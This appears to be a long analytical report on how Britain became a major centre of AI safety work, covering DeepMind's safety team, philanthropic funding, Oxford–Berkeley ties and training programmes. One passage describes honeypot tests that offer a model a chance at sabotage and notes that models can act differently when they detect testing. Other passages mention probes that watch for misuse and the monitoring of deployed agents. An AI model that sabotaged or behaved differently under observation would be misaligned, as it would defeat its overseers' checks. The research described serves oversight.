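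Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, argues that DeepMind's history does not fit the suspicion that AI companies support safety research mainly to look responsible and to recruit from effective altruism. In 2010 almost nobody outside FHI and the Singularity Institute worked on AGI safety, and showing an interest in it hurt a researcher's prospects. Rohin Shah leads the company's AGI safety team and was recruiting for it, so he is not neutral, but his argument is good when applied to the founders. It is weaker when applied to Google, which bought the company later and for other reasons.

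Legg's beliefs affected DeepMind before it had a safety team. He raised AI safety with job applicants to see how they reacted, and found that many thought it "completely bonkers". As part of its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, Google agreed to set up a board to review AI safety and ethics. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

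Even so, DeepMind had no AGI safety team for its first six years, while FHI was already employing technical safety researchers by 2012. Having a worried founder did not lead to safety jobs straight away, and perhaps it could not have, since there was little advanced AI to experiment on in 2010.

### The safety team

By 2022 DeepMind had two alignment teams. Shah and Irving (2022), in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, explain that the Alignment Team generated approaches and the Scalable Alignment Team tried to make them work on the largest models. The Scalable Alignment Team's best-known idea was debate. A person may be unable to judge whether an AI system's answer to a hard question is right, so the researchers train two copies of the system to argue against each other before a human judge. If a false claim is easier to attack than to defend, an honest debater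 should win, and the judge can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

The Alignment Team had a looser programme. Its members could work on almost anything if they could explain how it would reduce existential risk and persuade enough colleagues to join. They included Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar, Mary Phuong and Vikrant Varma, whose names appear on the posts collected in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022).

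The two teams later merged into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. In August 2024 its leaders were Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Legg as executive sponsor. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team's summary of its work that month, says it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. A member said the team's size could defensibly be put anywhere between 30 and 50, depending on who was counted. Those figures imply a team of roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. DeepMind's safety team was therefore quite small until shortly before the government founded AISI, and most of its growth happened in the same years that other safety groups grew.

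The 2024 figure seems to be the latest public one. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), work on severe risks from Google's most capable models has since spread to many teams across the company, so a newer figure would be hard to interpret. The range of 30 to 50 also leaves out people who work on the safety of current products.

Shah wrote in 2025 that he was "pretty unsure" whether Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the field, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on his team. His rough comparison excludes the foundation's large grants for AI governance and a $30 million grant to OpenAI, as well as several Google teams doing related research. But if the two sums are close, then one employer, with most of its safety staff in London, has funded about as much technical safety research as the field's main donor.

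### A labour market

DeepMind's safety staff also help the field by training many people who then work elsewhere. In the year to February 2025, about ten of them supervised some 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say that many of the people the team has advised now work on safety full-time, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and other places. They give no numbers. Much of this supervision takes place through international programmes, so an unknown share of the benefit went to other countries.

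There is little evidence that DeepMind's staff seeded the rest of British technical research. Nobody seems to have published a tally of their moves. The clearest case is Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the 2022 recruitment notice with Shah and later became chief scientist of AISI. Junior staff change jobs without anyone writing about it, so the true number of moves is certainly higher. Neither Apollo Research nor Conjecture, the two largest private newcomers in the technical headcount, began as a DeepMind spin-off.

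The effect on the wider market for AI researchers is easier to see. American companies are now expanding in the city that DeepMind chose, and several of them in the same district. As well as Anthropic's space for 800 people and OpenAI's first permanent British office, Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London*, lists a London headquarters for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. AI companies as a whole have taken much more office space in London than before:

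| Period | London office space signed for by AI companies |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 130,000 sq ft |
| 2025 | 211,000 sq ft |
| January to April 2026 | 565,000 sq ft |

AI companies had another 288,000 square feet of London office space under offer in 2026. An executive at the developer British Land told CNBC it was "all about talent". Developers have an interest in saying so, but Hassabis agrees, and it is hard to think of another reason to pay London rents. DeepMind probably deserves a good part of the credit for that talent, since it gave AI researchers a reason to come to London or stay there when few other companies did.

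Britain was already second in 2025, so these offices cannot explain how it got there. They could help it stay second if enough of the new jobs are in safety. But they could also hurt the non-profits and AISI. Constantin finds that the newcomers are already driving up the cost of hiring the people British start-ups want, and safety organisations recruit many of the same people.

### Whether researchers came for DeepMind

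If Oxford had already persuaded the people DeepMind hired that AI safety mattered, and they would have worked in Britain anyway, DeepMind deserves less credit for the British field. The evidence from five publicly documented careers is mixed.

Jan Leike is the best case for Oxford, though not a simple one. He was at FHI before he joined DeepMind, but he had written his doctorate in Australia under Marcus Hutter, who had also supervised Legg, so he could have heard of AI risk through either FHI or Hutter. Dafoe, who also moved from FHI, is a clearer example. Shah came from Berkeley, where he joined the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in the fourth year of his doctorate, after he became convinced that safe AI was important, according to his CHAI page, *Rohin Shah*. Irving had worked at OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*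 (Filan, 2025), Albanie had been an assistant professor working on computer vision.

Two of the five came through Oxford, two from the Bay Area and one from mainstream computer science. Five prominent people are not a fair sample of a team of 30 to 50, but they show that DeepMind did more than hire people who had taken up AI safety at Oxford. Shah and Irving left the Bay Area, the field's first centre, for jobs in London.

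In 2022 every job on DeepMind's two safety teams was in London, and foreign applicants had to be willing to move there. Shah and Irving advertised the jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most readers already knew the argument for working on AI risk. In 2026 DeepMind was still looking for safety researchers who accepted that AGI might come soon and might threaten humanity's existence. DeepMind therefore mostly hired people who were already interested in AI safety, whether through Oxford, Berkeley or their own reading, and its choice of London determined where they lived.

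DeepMind also tried to persuade its own staff that AGI could be dangerous. In 2022 its Alignment Team ran a two-hour workshop on the subject for more than 100 colleagues. Legg started an internal group for people interested in AGI, which by 2023 had about 600 members, a quarter of the staff. Members could be enthusiastic about AGI without worrying about it, so the group's size is weak evidence of how many people Legg persuaded.

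DeepMind's pull towards London has weakened since 2022. By February 2025 most of its safety jobs were also open to people in San Francisco or Mountain View. Shah told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the company was by then split fairly evenly between London and the Bay Area, although the safety team was still centred in London. He thought the team's papers got less attention as a result, because ideas in the field spread largely by word of mouth and the team was "a little bit less plugged into" the conversation in California. A safety team with no history in London might well choose the Bay Area today.

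### DeepMind's offices in Canada and France

If a leading AI laboratory creates safety research wherever it opens an office, Google DeepMind's other offices should have some nearby. The company lists offices in Montreal, Toronto, Paris and Zurich, among other cities, and none in Germany. It opened in Montreal in 2017 and in Paris in 2018, both after the London safety team had started.

Safety research does not seem to have grown much around the Montreal and Paris offices. The safety team's recruitment notices of 2022 and 2025 did not list either city. According to the 2026 notice, location is flexible, but most people will be most productive in San Francisco or London. Individual researchers in the two offices may well work on safety, but the company has not built a team in either city that it recruits for publicly. The local organisations in the field headcount did not come from these offices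 either. LawZero in Montreal was Yoshua Bengio's project, and the French groups SaferAI and CeSIA started independently.

So an office of a leading laboratory is not enough on its own. Defenders of the DeepMind explanation can reply, probably rightly, that Montreal and Paris are branches, while London had the headquarters, the founder who cared about safety and the managers who could create a new team. But this makes the explanation narrower, because it now depends on where Legg and Hassabis worked. Canada or France could have had any number of Google's AI researchers without getting a safety team.

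### A strange cause of safety research

DeepMind set out to build AGI, which its own safety team feared. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everybody might reasonably say that the company created the problem and then hired a few dozen people to work on it.

The history partly supports this objection. Hassabis hoped to unite the best researchers in a single careful project, an idea that people at the company compared to the Manhattan Project. In 2015 Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. By Mallaby's account, they used what they heard there about the company's plans when they helped to start OpenAI. The meeting thus contributed to a rival laboratory and to the race Hassabis had wanted to avoid. He told Mallaby "This is wartime" after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

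But this is mainly an objection to DeepMind's effect on the world, and a company can make AI more dangerous while also leading more people to work on making it safe. The two are likely to go together, since people have more reason to study a danger that is getting closer.

Legg had an answer to the stronger charge that the whole strategy was backwards. In the 2011 interview he described a "chicken and egg" problem, in which nobody can make a machine safe without understanding how it will work, and nobody will understand that without making progress towards building it. He thought some theory was possible in advance, but that purely abstract analysis would be shaky. Engineers often check that a design is safe before they build it, but in 2011 nobody had a design to check, and much of today's safety research is on large language models, which few people expected then.

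Shah makes the practical version of Legg's argument, which is that his team can do research that would be hard to do outside such a company because it has Google's best models, large amounts of computing power and confidential knowledge of how the company trained the models. One example from 2026 is the team's honeypot evaluations, which give a model an opportunity for sabotage that an aligned model would be very unlikely to take. Models can behave differently when they notice they are being tested, so the researchers take the situations from real use of the model, which outsiders cannot normally see. In another example from that year, the team helped put probes into Gemini, Google's main model. A probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and installing one meant changing many parts of the system that serves Gemini to the public.

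This argument applies to only some technical work. Shah himself steers his colleagues towards outside collaborations when a project does not need the company's advantages. The team has also released tools for looking inside Gemma, Google's family of smaller open models, so that academics can do interpretability research without access to Gemini.

Access to DeepMind's models matters more than being near its offices, so a researcher in Edinburgh who can use Gemini is better placed than one across the street from DeepMind who can't. AISI and DeepMind have worked together to study the monitoring of deployed AI agents. Being in the same city presumably made that easier, but AISI also tests models from companies in California. Being near a laboratory helps mostly because people hear about jobs, meet collaborators and can change employers without moving house.

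### Britain without DeepMind

The 2025 headcount allows a rough test of how much DeepMind mattered. By that count, the company had 40 of Britain's 265 FTEs, 30 of them technical. If all 40 had been in the United States instead, Britain would still be second, though its share of the field would fall from 24 to 21 per cent and its share of technical work from 20 to 15 per cent.

A supporter of the DeepMind explanation would say that removing only DeepMind from the count ignores its influence on other organisations. A count much more generous to that explanation would also remove AISI and Apollo Research, on the assumption that they could not have found their staff without the labour market DeepMind helped to create. Britain would then have 131 FTEs, still more than the 45 listed for China or the few dozen in Canada and France, but only 20 of the 131 would be technical.

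These sums assume that the rest of the world would have been the same without DeepMind, which is unrealistic. There might have been no OpenAI, or a later one, and a much smaller field everywhere. On that assumption, they suggest that DeepMind was probably not necessary for Britain to have the second-largest number of people working on AI safety. But Britain may have needed DeepMind to become a centre of technical research as well as governance, if AISI and Apollo depended on it. That is doubtful for AISI, because the government could itself offer money and access to models, and could recruit from abroad.

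## The case for donors' choices

The case for donors' choices is that where people could study catastrophic risk from AI depended on private money, because academic funders would not pay for the subject and a few rich individuals would. DeepMind had funding from investors and later from Google, but the early university groups had nothing to sell and relied on gifts.

Academic funders usually ask experts to rank competing proposals. Sandberg writes that they prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these. It needed money to build the track record that would let it compete for grants. A private donor could solve this problem quickly, since Bostrom had to convince only one person.

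### The main gifts

The table gives the main sums up to 2018. The figures for FHI's money come from Sandberg, the figure for Jaan Tallinn's gift comes from Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, and the figure for the Leverhulme Trust's grant comes from *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015).

| Donor | Year | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
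|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through his school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | FHI | £1.3m | Starting and running the institute |
| The Martin School | 2012–2014 | FHI | £1.2m | Research on long-range technological change |
| A small number of private individuals | Before 2016 | FHI | £760,000 | Not specified |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Nearly $200,000 | Starting the centre |
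| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | FHI | £0.9m | Research on systemic risk in insurance |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | FHI researchers | $1.8m | AI safety and strategy |
| European Research Council (public money) | 2015 | FHI | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Leverhulme Trust | 2015 | Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | £10m | A ten-year research centre |
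| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | FHI | £1.6m | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | FHI | Up to £13.3m | AI governance, biosecurity and training |

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and it funded researchers through an open round of grants. Most of FHI's share, $1.5 million, went to a new centre for AI strategy under Bostrom, according to Timelines Wiki.

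According to Sandberg, the Martin School provided 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, and Amlin and private donors provided 20 per cent each. These percentages match the sums in the table only if one excludes the European money and the Future of Life Institute's grants, so they overstate how much FHI depended on Martin. But he was easily its most important supporter for the first few years.

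Martin's first £1.3 million averages about £200,000 a year, enough for a few salaries. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award allowed for more than 20 times as much per year.

### Money with and without conditions

Public money reached FHI almost from the start, when the European Union paid for ENHANCE, the institute's early project on human enhancement. That is consistent with the case for donors' choices, because the money was for a subject other than AI safety. In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, somebody at FHI complained that without enough unrestricted funds "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing less relevant work. The commenter also worried that private donors would take that work as a reason not to give.

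Private money could have the same problem. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a systemic risk by all relying on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes. FHI worked on this for several years, produced a scoring system for such risks and then passed the research to another Oxford institute. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit". Even the Martin School's second grant, which had a broad brief, partly funded a well-known study of how many jobs computers might take over.

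So the important difference was whether the money let researchers choose their subject. Martin's original gift did, but nearly everything FHI received from governments and companies before 2015 did not.

### How the Cambridge centres began

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype and sold his shares after eBay bought the company. In 2007 he came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and spent most of a year reading the rest of Yudkowsky's work. The two later met for four hours in a California café, and Tallinn gave $5,000 to Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute.

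In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price. Price told the Future of Life Institute that he started a conversation because Tallinn was one of the founders of Skype. In CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die from an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price took up a chair at Cambridge in October 2011. He and Tallinn founded CSER with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, in November 2012, according to *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for the 2021 research assessment.

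At first, the centre had no premises and no long-term funding. A post by its acting manager, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, explains that Tallinn's money paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and time to write grant applications. It also paid FHI for part of the manager's working week, so FHI could hire part-time help to cover for him.

The first application went to the European Research Council in January 2013 and asked for enough money to run a research programme for five years. Bostrom was among the applicants. The proposal passed the first two rounds of assessment and was highly ranked, but CSER reported that the council did not select it in the last round. Two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, kept the centre going. Wage worked in finance and was a member of 80,000 Hours, so at least one early donor to Cambridge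 came from the effective altruism movement.

CSER's next big proposal succeeded. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking". Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, worked with Price and the Cambridge humanities centre that hosted CSER on a proposal for a centre on the future of AI. In December 2015 the trust awarded £10 million over ten years. Price became director of the new Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The plan included partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and about ten postdoctoral jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the length of the grant was especially important, because talented people could now expect lasting careers in the field.

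The Leverhulme grant was about 75 times Tallinn's initial gift. Tallinn deserves only part of the credit for it, since other donors had contributed and Cambridge had lent the project some famous names. The new centre also covered more than catastrophic risk, including autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence. But Tallinn's money paid for the people who wrote the applications, and probably no one else would have paid them in 2012.

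Tallinn also got the academic standing he wanted for the subject. When Cambridge announced CSER, Price said he hoped to give technological risks the "academic respectability" they deserved, according to the University of Cambridge. Tallinn told Popular Science that climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, which the centre also worked on, were "really just gateway drugs" that would lead academics to AI.

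### When academic funders changed their minds

The European Research Council turned down CSER's bid after the final round, but in September 2015 it awarded Bostrom €2 million. Leverhulme's £10 million followed three months later. Between the rejection and these awards, Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, Musk had put money into AI safety, and a conference in Puerto Rico had brought AI researchers together with people worried about the risks. Any of these could have helped secure the later funding.

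The claim that academic funders would not support the subject is therefore true of roughly the first ten years. Even then it needs qualifying, because funders who rank a proposal highly and narrowly reject it are not dismissing its subject. The European grant to Bostrom was officially for research on decision-making under extreme uncertainty, a more conventional topic than AI takeover. Private donors mattered most before 2015, when researchers without their money would often have worked on something else.

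### Open Philanthropy's large grant

Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant is the largest in FHI's history, and was then the largest donation the Oxford philosophy faculty had ever received. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years, but Open Philanthropy had committed only $12,250,810 of this, or about £9 million. The rest was conditional on FHI being able to hire people. The money was for biosecurity and general research on humanity's future as well as AI.

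Sandberg says a large part of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped it altogether. Open Philanthropy still recommended another $3.1 million for FHI's training programmes in 2021, and $400,000 for administrative costs through a separate charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. By then, however, the halt on hiring was a bigger obstacle for FHI than a lack of money.

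The grants helped build FHI's governance team, which later left the university as GovAI and is now the largest British employer in the non-technical headcount. The training programme also brought in young researchers who later worked elsewhere in the field. Open Philanthropy probably made the British governance community considerably larger, but nobody can say by how much, partly because FHI left some of the money unspent.

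### Whether the money followed the people

Donors could have sent their money elsewhere. Tallinn lives in Estonia and often flies researchers there to talk. Open Philanthropy's office is in San Francisco. By early 2018 Tallinn had given more than $600,000 to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in California, compared with $310,000 to FHI and the $200,000 that started CSER. He was spreading his money among 11 organisations, hoping that one of their approaches would work.

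Most of the British money seems to have followed people who already had jobs in Britain. Bostrom had been at Oxford since 2003, and Price and Rees were professors at Cambridge before CSER existed. Tallinn could have met Price in any city, but because Price held a chair at Cambridge, a centre he ran was most likely to be there.

Researchers had also influenced the donors. Yudkowsky's essays convinced Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy's officer said that Bostrom's work had affected its decisions. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 grant for Open Philanthropy, had worked at FHI from 2013 to 2014, so he was well placed to judge the institute but hardly neutral. Some of the apparent effect of donors' choices was therefore an effect of Oxford, because the institute had helped persuade the people who later funded it.

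Martin's gift is the hardest to explain in this way. Bostrom was already at Oxford, but his research fellowship ended in 2005, the year FHI began. Without the gift, he might well have taken a job in another country.

Montreal is a useful comparison because the same donor supported research there and in Britain at almost the same time. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI $1,995,425 for general support. That July it gave Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal $2.4 million over four years for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) breaks this down into $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues and $800,000 for two professors at McGill University.

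Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's group in Montreal $400,000 a year for safety research, the most he said it could use productively. His institute, Mila, was already fairly well funded, but the foundation hoped that talented students passing through would take an interest in safety. Some of the foundation's technical advisers had doubts about Bengio's research plan, but it considered the grant worthwhile. It later gave Mila another $2 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research*.

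These grants did not produce a large, dedicated safety community in Montreal. The field headcount may have missed some of the students and professors the grants supported, but it lists no organisation there like GovAI. FHI could use much more money in 2018 because it already had a governance team to expand and a plan for a training programme. Montreal never received a grant as large as FHI's, which could support the donors' explanation, but the 2017 grant was as large as the recipients thought they could use. Money seems to have made the biggest difference where somebody already wanted to build an AI safety organisation.

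The small early gifts were probably more decisive than the large later ones. Martin's first grant and Tallinn's gift to CSER came to less than £1.5 million together. If Open Philanthropy had refused in 2018, Britain would still have had FHI, both Cambridge centres and a young governance team, and other funders had shown an interest by then. If Martin had refused in 2005, Oxford might have had no institute for Open Philanthropy to support. The case for Tallinn's gift is a little weaker, because two other donors came forward fairly soon, but they were adding to a centre he had helped to start.

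Donors' choices explain much less about technical research. AISI and Google DeepMind, which do not depend on donations, have 80 of Britain's 119 technical FTEs but only 35 of its 146 non-technical ones. Like the Oxford explanation, this one works best for governance and general research on risk.

### Who pays now

The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and says it wants to help more funders find good projects (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its grants for all causes came to over $650 million in 2024, according to an encyclopaedia article, *Coefficient Giving*. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with about $2 million of his money.

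British groups still receive gifts from both. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, gives some examples from 2025:

- £1,268,000 from Open Philanthropy for the London Initiative for Safe AI, on the page *London Initiative for Safe AI*;
- £845,790 from Open Philanthropy for ARENA, a programme that trains research engineers, on *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*;
- $756,000 from Tallinn for GovAI, including money pledged to match other gifts, on *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*;
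- $200,000 from Tallinn for the Center on Long-Term Risk, on *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*.

These four British grants come to about $3.6 million. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several funders, including these two, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, has a grant of $36 million, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The comparison is rough, because the British grants are only examples and the American commitments may cover several years. But Britain's position does not depend on donors preferring British groups to American ones.

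AI companies have become donors too. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power to three research groups led by British universities. International Business Times UK's *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) gives the value as $250 million in its headline and £250 million in its summary. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) also uses dollars, and notes that the support is computing capacity rather than grant payments. It could let universities run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but it will not pay salaries.

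According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company has given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI set up. Contributions from the government and other partners had brought the programme's funding to £27 million by the time UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants. The programme accepts researchers from all over the world, so money raised in Britain also strengthens groups elsewhere.

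A few donors now choose partly by country. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. British groups are obvious candidates, but so are groups in Canada, Germany and France. Much larger sums may follow. In September 2026 Stan reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies going public.

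Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to people from a British institution, but most of the benefit may go to California. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving had been AISI's chief scientist, and other founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research non-profit. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

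Resolution plans a large office in Berkeley, with some researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It aims for 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, while AISI had 50 technical FTEs in the 2025 headcount. The British government had assembled much of the founding team, but its members could use a donor's money to set up in the Bay Area.

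## The case for English and ties to Berkeley

Resolution's founders could leave British employers and set up in Berkeley because AI safety researchers in the two countries already knew one another. Some people think such ties also explain how Britain became a centre. On this view, AI safety was an American movement that spread most easily to Britain, because people there spoke English, read the same websites and often visited the United States.

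This explanation combines language, an online community and personal contact, which do not always go together. A student in Vienna can belong to an English-language forum, and an Australian may never have met anyone from Berkeley. If language mattered most, Canada, Ireland and Australia should have done about as well as Britain for their size. If the forum mattered most, safety research should have grown wherever its readers lived. If personal contact mattered most, the research should have grown in the places that people from Berkeley visited and worked with.

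### One online community

Much of the online community grew out of a blog that began in Oxford. FHI started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about rationality and the future, and Sandberg calls it a seed for LessWrong. Its main writers were two Americans, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who was a research associate of FHI. Yudkowsky's posts later became the core of LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

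LessWrong then helped Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute in Berkeley, to recruit. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it wrote that it had spent 12 years mostly on building a movement, through LessWrong and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. It also listed more than 50 pieces of original research on LessWrong, in fields such as decision theory and mathematical logic. Very little of this work appeared in academic journals.

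But the forum also reached people in countries that never developed a centre. The newsletter introduced four new research associates, none with any stated connection to Britain. Benja Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna, Mihály Barasz had studied in Budapest and worked at Google, and the other two had American degrees. Tallinn, an Estonian, had also come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays.

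Even these few people show that readers did not have to live in an English-speaking country. The forum helps to explain why they took an interest in AI safety, but not where they worked, because they still needed an employer. Before 2012, FHI was the only option for almost anyone who wanted to do this work in Europe.

### Visits between Oxford and Berkeley

Personal contact between the two institutes goes back at least to FHI's 2008 conference, where Yudkowsky spoke. By early 2012 they were working together closely. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, somebody asked why the forum had so little on strategic questions, such as which technologies to speed up or slow down. Someone evidently from inside the Singularity Institute replied that almost none of the work was public, and described "thousands upon thousands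 of hours of dialogue" among researchers at the two institutes and a few others. "Carl", almost certainly the institute's researcher Carl Shulman, had been in Oxford for two weeks and worked with FHI's staff on strategy almost every day.

The thread was about a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software. FHI had held its own workshop on the subject in 2007 and published a technical roadmap the next year. After its 2011 summit, the Singularity Institute gathered people to discuss whether humanity should try to develop the technology faster. They tentatively decided that it should not, mainly because this might make superintelligence arrive sooner. People in America were now working on a subject FHI had helped to establish and asking the kind of question FHI liked to ask.

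Staff travelled in both directions later that year. FHI's Stuart Armstrong spoke at the Singularity Summit about a paper he had written with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. Two other people at the institute had collected 257 predictions about AI for them, including 95 about when it would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala found that many of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whether people made them in the 1950s or the 2000s. The findings turned out to rest on an error in the data, but the paper is still good evidence that the institutes shared work. In December, Shulman gave a talk at a conference in Oxford, where the Singularity Institute also awarded a $1,000 prize for a paper on safe AI design.

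The collaboration continued after the institute became MIRI. FHI hosted a joint workshop on the technical research agenda, and the visitors included Katja Grace of MIRI and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. In 2015 Armstrong published a paper with Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The next year FHI and MIRI ran a joint series of talks, including one by Jan Leike. MIRI said it often did its strategic research with FHI.

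Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two institutes. The figure of "thousands of hours" is an insider's estimate, made in reply to a complaint that little had appeared in public. But the papers, talks and workshops leave no real doubt that the two groups worked together regularly. The same few people appear repeatedly, which is unsurprising because only a few people anywhere worked on AI risk full-time.

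### How DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel

The first large investment in DeepMind may have been the most valuable thing Britain got from these ties. Thiel had been one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping the company reach Thiel.

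The introduction took place around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house and, knowing that Thiel loved chess, talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. According to Business Insider, Thiel was impressed and agreed to meet all three founders the next day.

Hassabis said he spent a year preparing for that meeting, so he might have found another way to reach Thiel, but an introduction from someone whose work Thiel already funded must have helped. The connection probably depended on Legg, who had won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", according to Mallaby's history, as quoted in the LessWrong *Book Review*.

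This is good evidence that ties to California mattered, but DeepMind's founders already lived in London and had their own plan. They used their contacts in California to find money, and founders in Toronto or Zurich with the same contacts could have done so too.

### Which way the influence ran

Until about 2015, Oxford influenced Berkeley at least as much as Berkeley influenced Oxford. The Singularity Institute began in 2000, five years before FHI, but Bostrom had written about superintelligence in 1997, while in London. FHI started the blog that led to LessWrong. In its 2012 newsletter, the Singularity Institute credited Bostrom with the term "existential risk" and used it to explain its purpose. Effective altruism also spread from Oxford to California, where it helped shape the largest foundation in the field.

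Ideas also passed from Berkeley to Oxford. The insider who described the 2012 talks wrote that much of the two institutes' strategy work from the previous five years was going into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. So although Bostrom, at Oxford, was its sole author, the book owed a good deal to people in Berkeley. Sandberg similarly says that with the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, FHI formalised discussions already going on in the wider community.

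The Oxford and Berkeley groups are better thought of as one small network. This helps to explain why FHI had so much influence for its size, and why people who became interested in AI risk in one country would consider a job in the other. It does not explain why part of the network was in Oxford, which had more to do with Bostrom's job there and James Martin's money.

The idea of an American movement spreading to Britain fits the 2020s better. By then Berkeley had many more safety organisations than Oxford, and one of them was sending people to London in groups.

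### Trainees in London

MATS, a training programme run from Berkeley, pairs people new to AI safety with experienced researchers. 80,000 Hours' *MATS Research* still lists connecting participants with the Berkeley research community as one of the programme's aims. In 2025, participants spent 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some could then continue in London for another 6 to 12 months, according to a notice copied by Longterm Wiki. In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS listed both Berkeley and London as bases for the main programme, with a stipend of $5,000 a month.

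MATS is large for such a small field. According to an unsigned analysis of its admissions, each group has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, so one in 18 received an offer. Neither the analysis nor the call for applications gives London's share of the places.

Most former participants seem to stay in the field. According to the 2025 notice, 80 per cent of them were in alignment work. A survey later that year received 123 replies, but its results are reported inconsistently. In the text of the analysis, the share working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the group, while in the accompanying table it is 83 to 100 per cent. People with good jobs were also more likely to reply. A few alumni work on making AI more capable. In an earlier MATS survey, three people who had finished the programme before the winter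 of 2023–24 said they did this work, two of them on pretraining teams at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model.

These figures don't show which city people ended up in, so it is unclear from them whether people who train in London stay there. They do suggest that personal contacts matter for getting a job. When asked in the 2025 survey how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 24 mentioned professional connections, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor.

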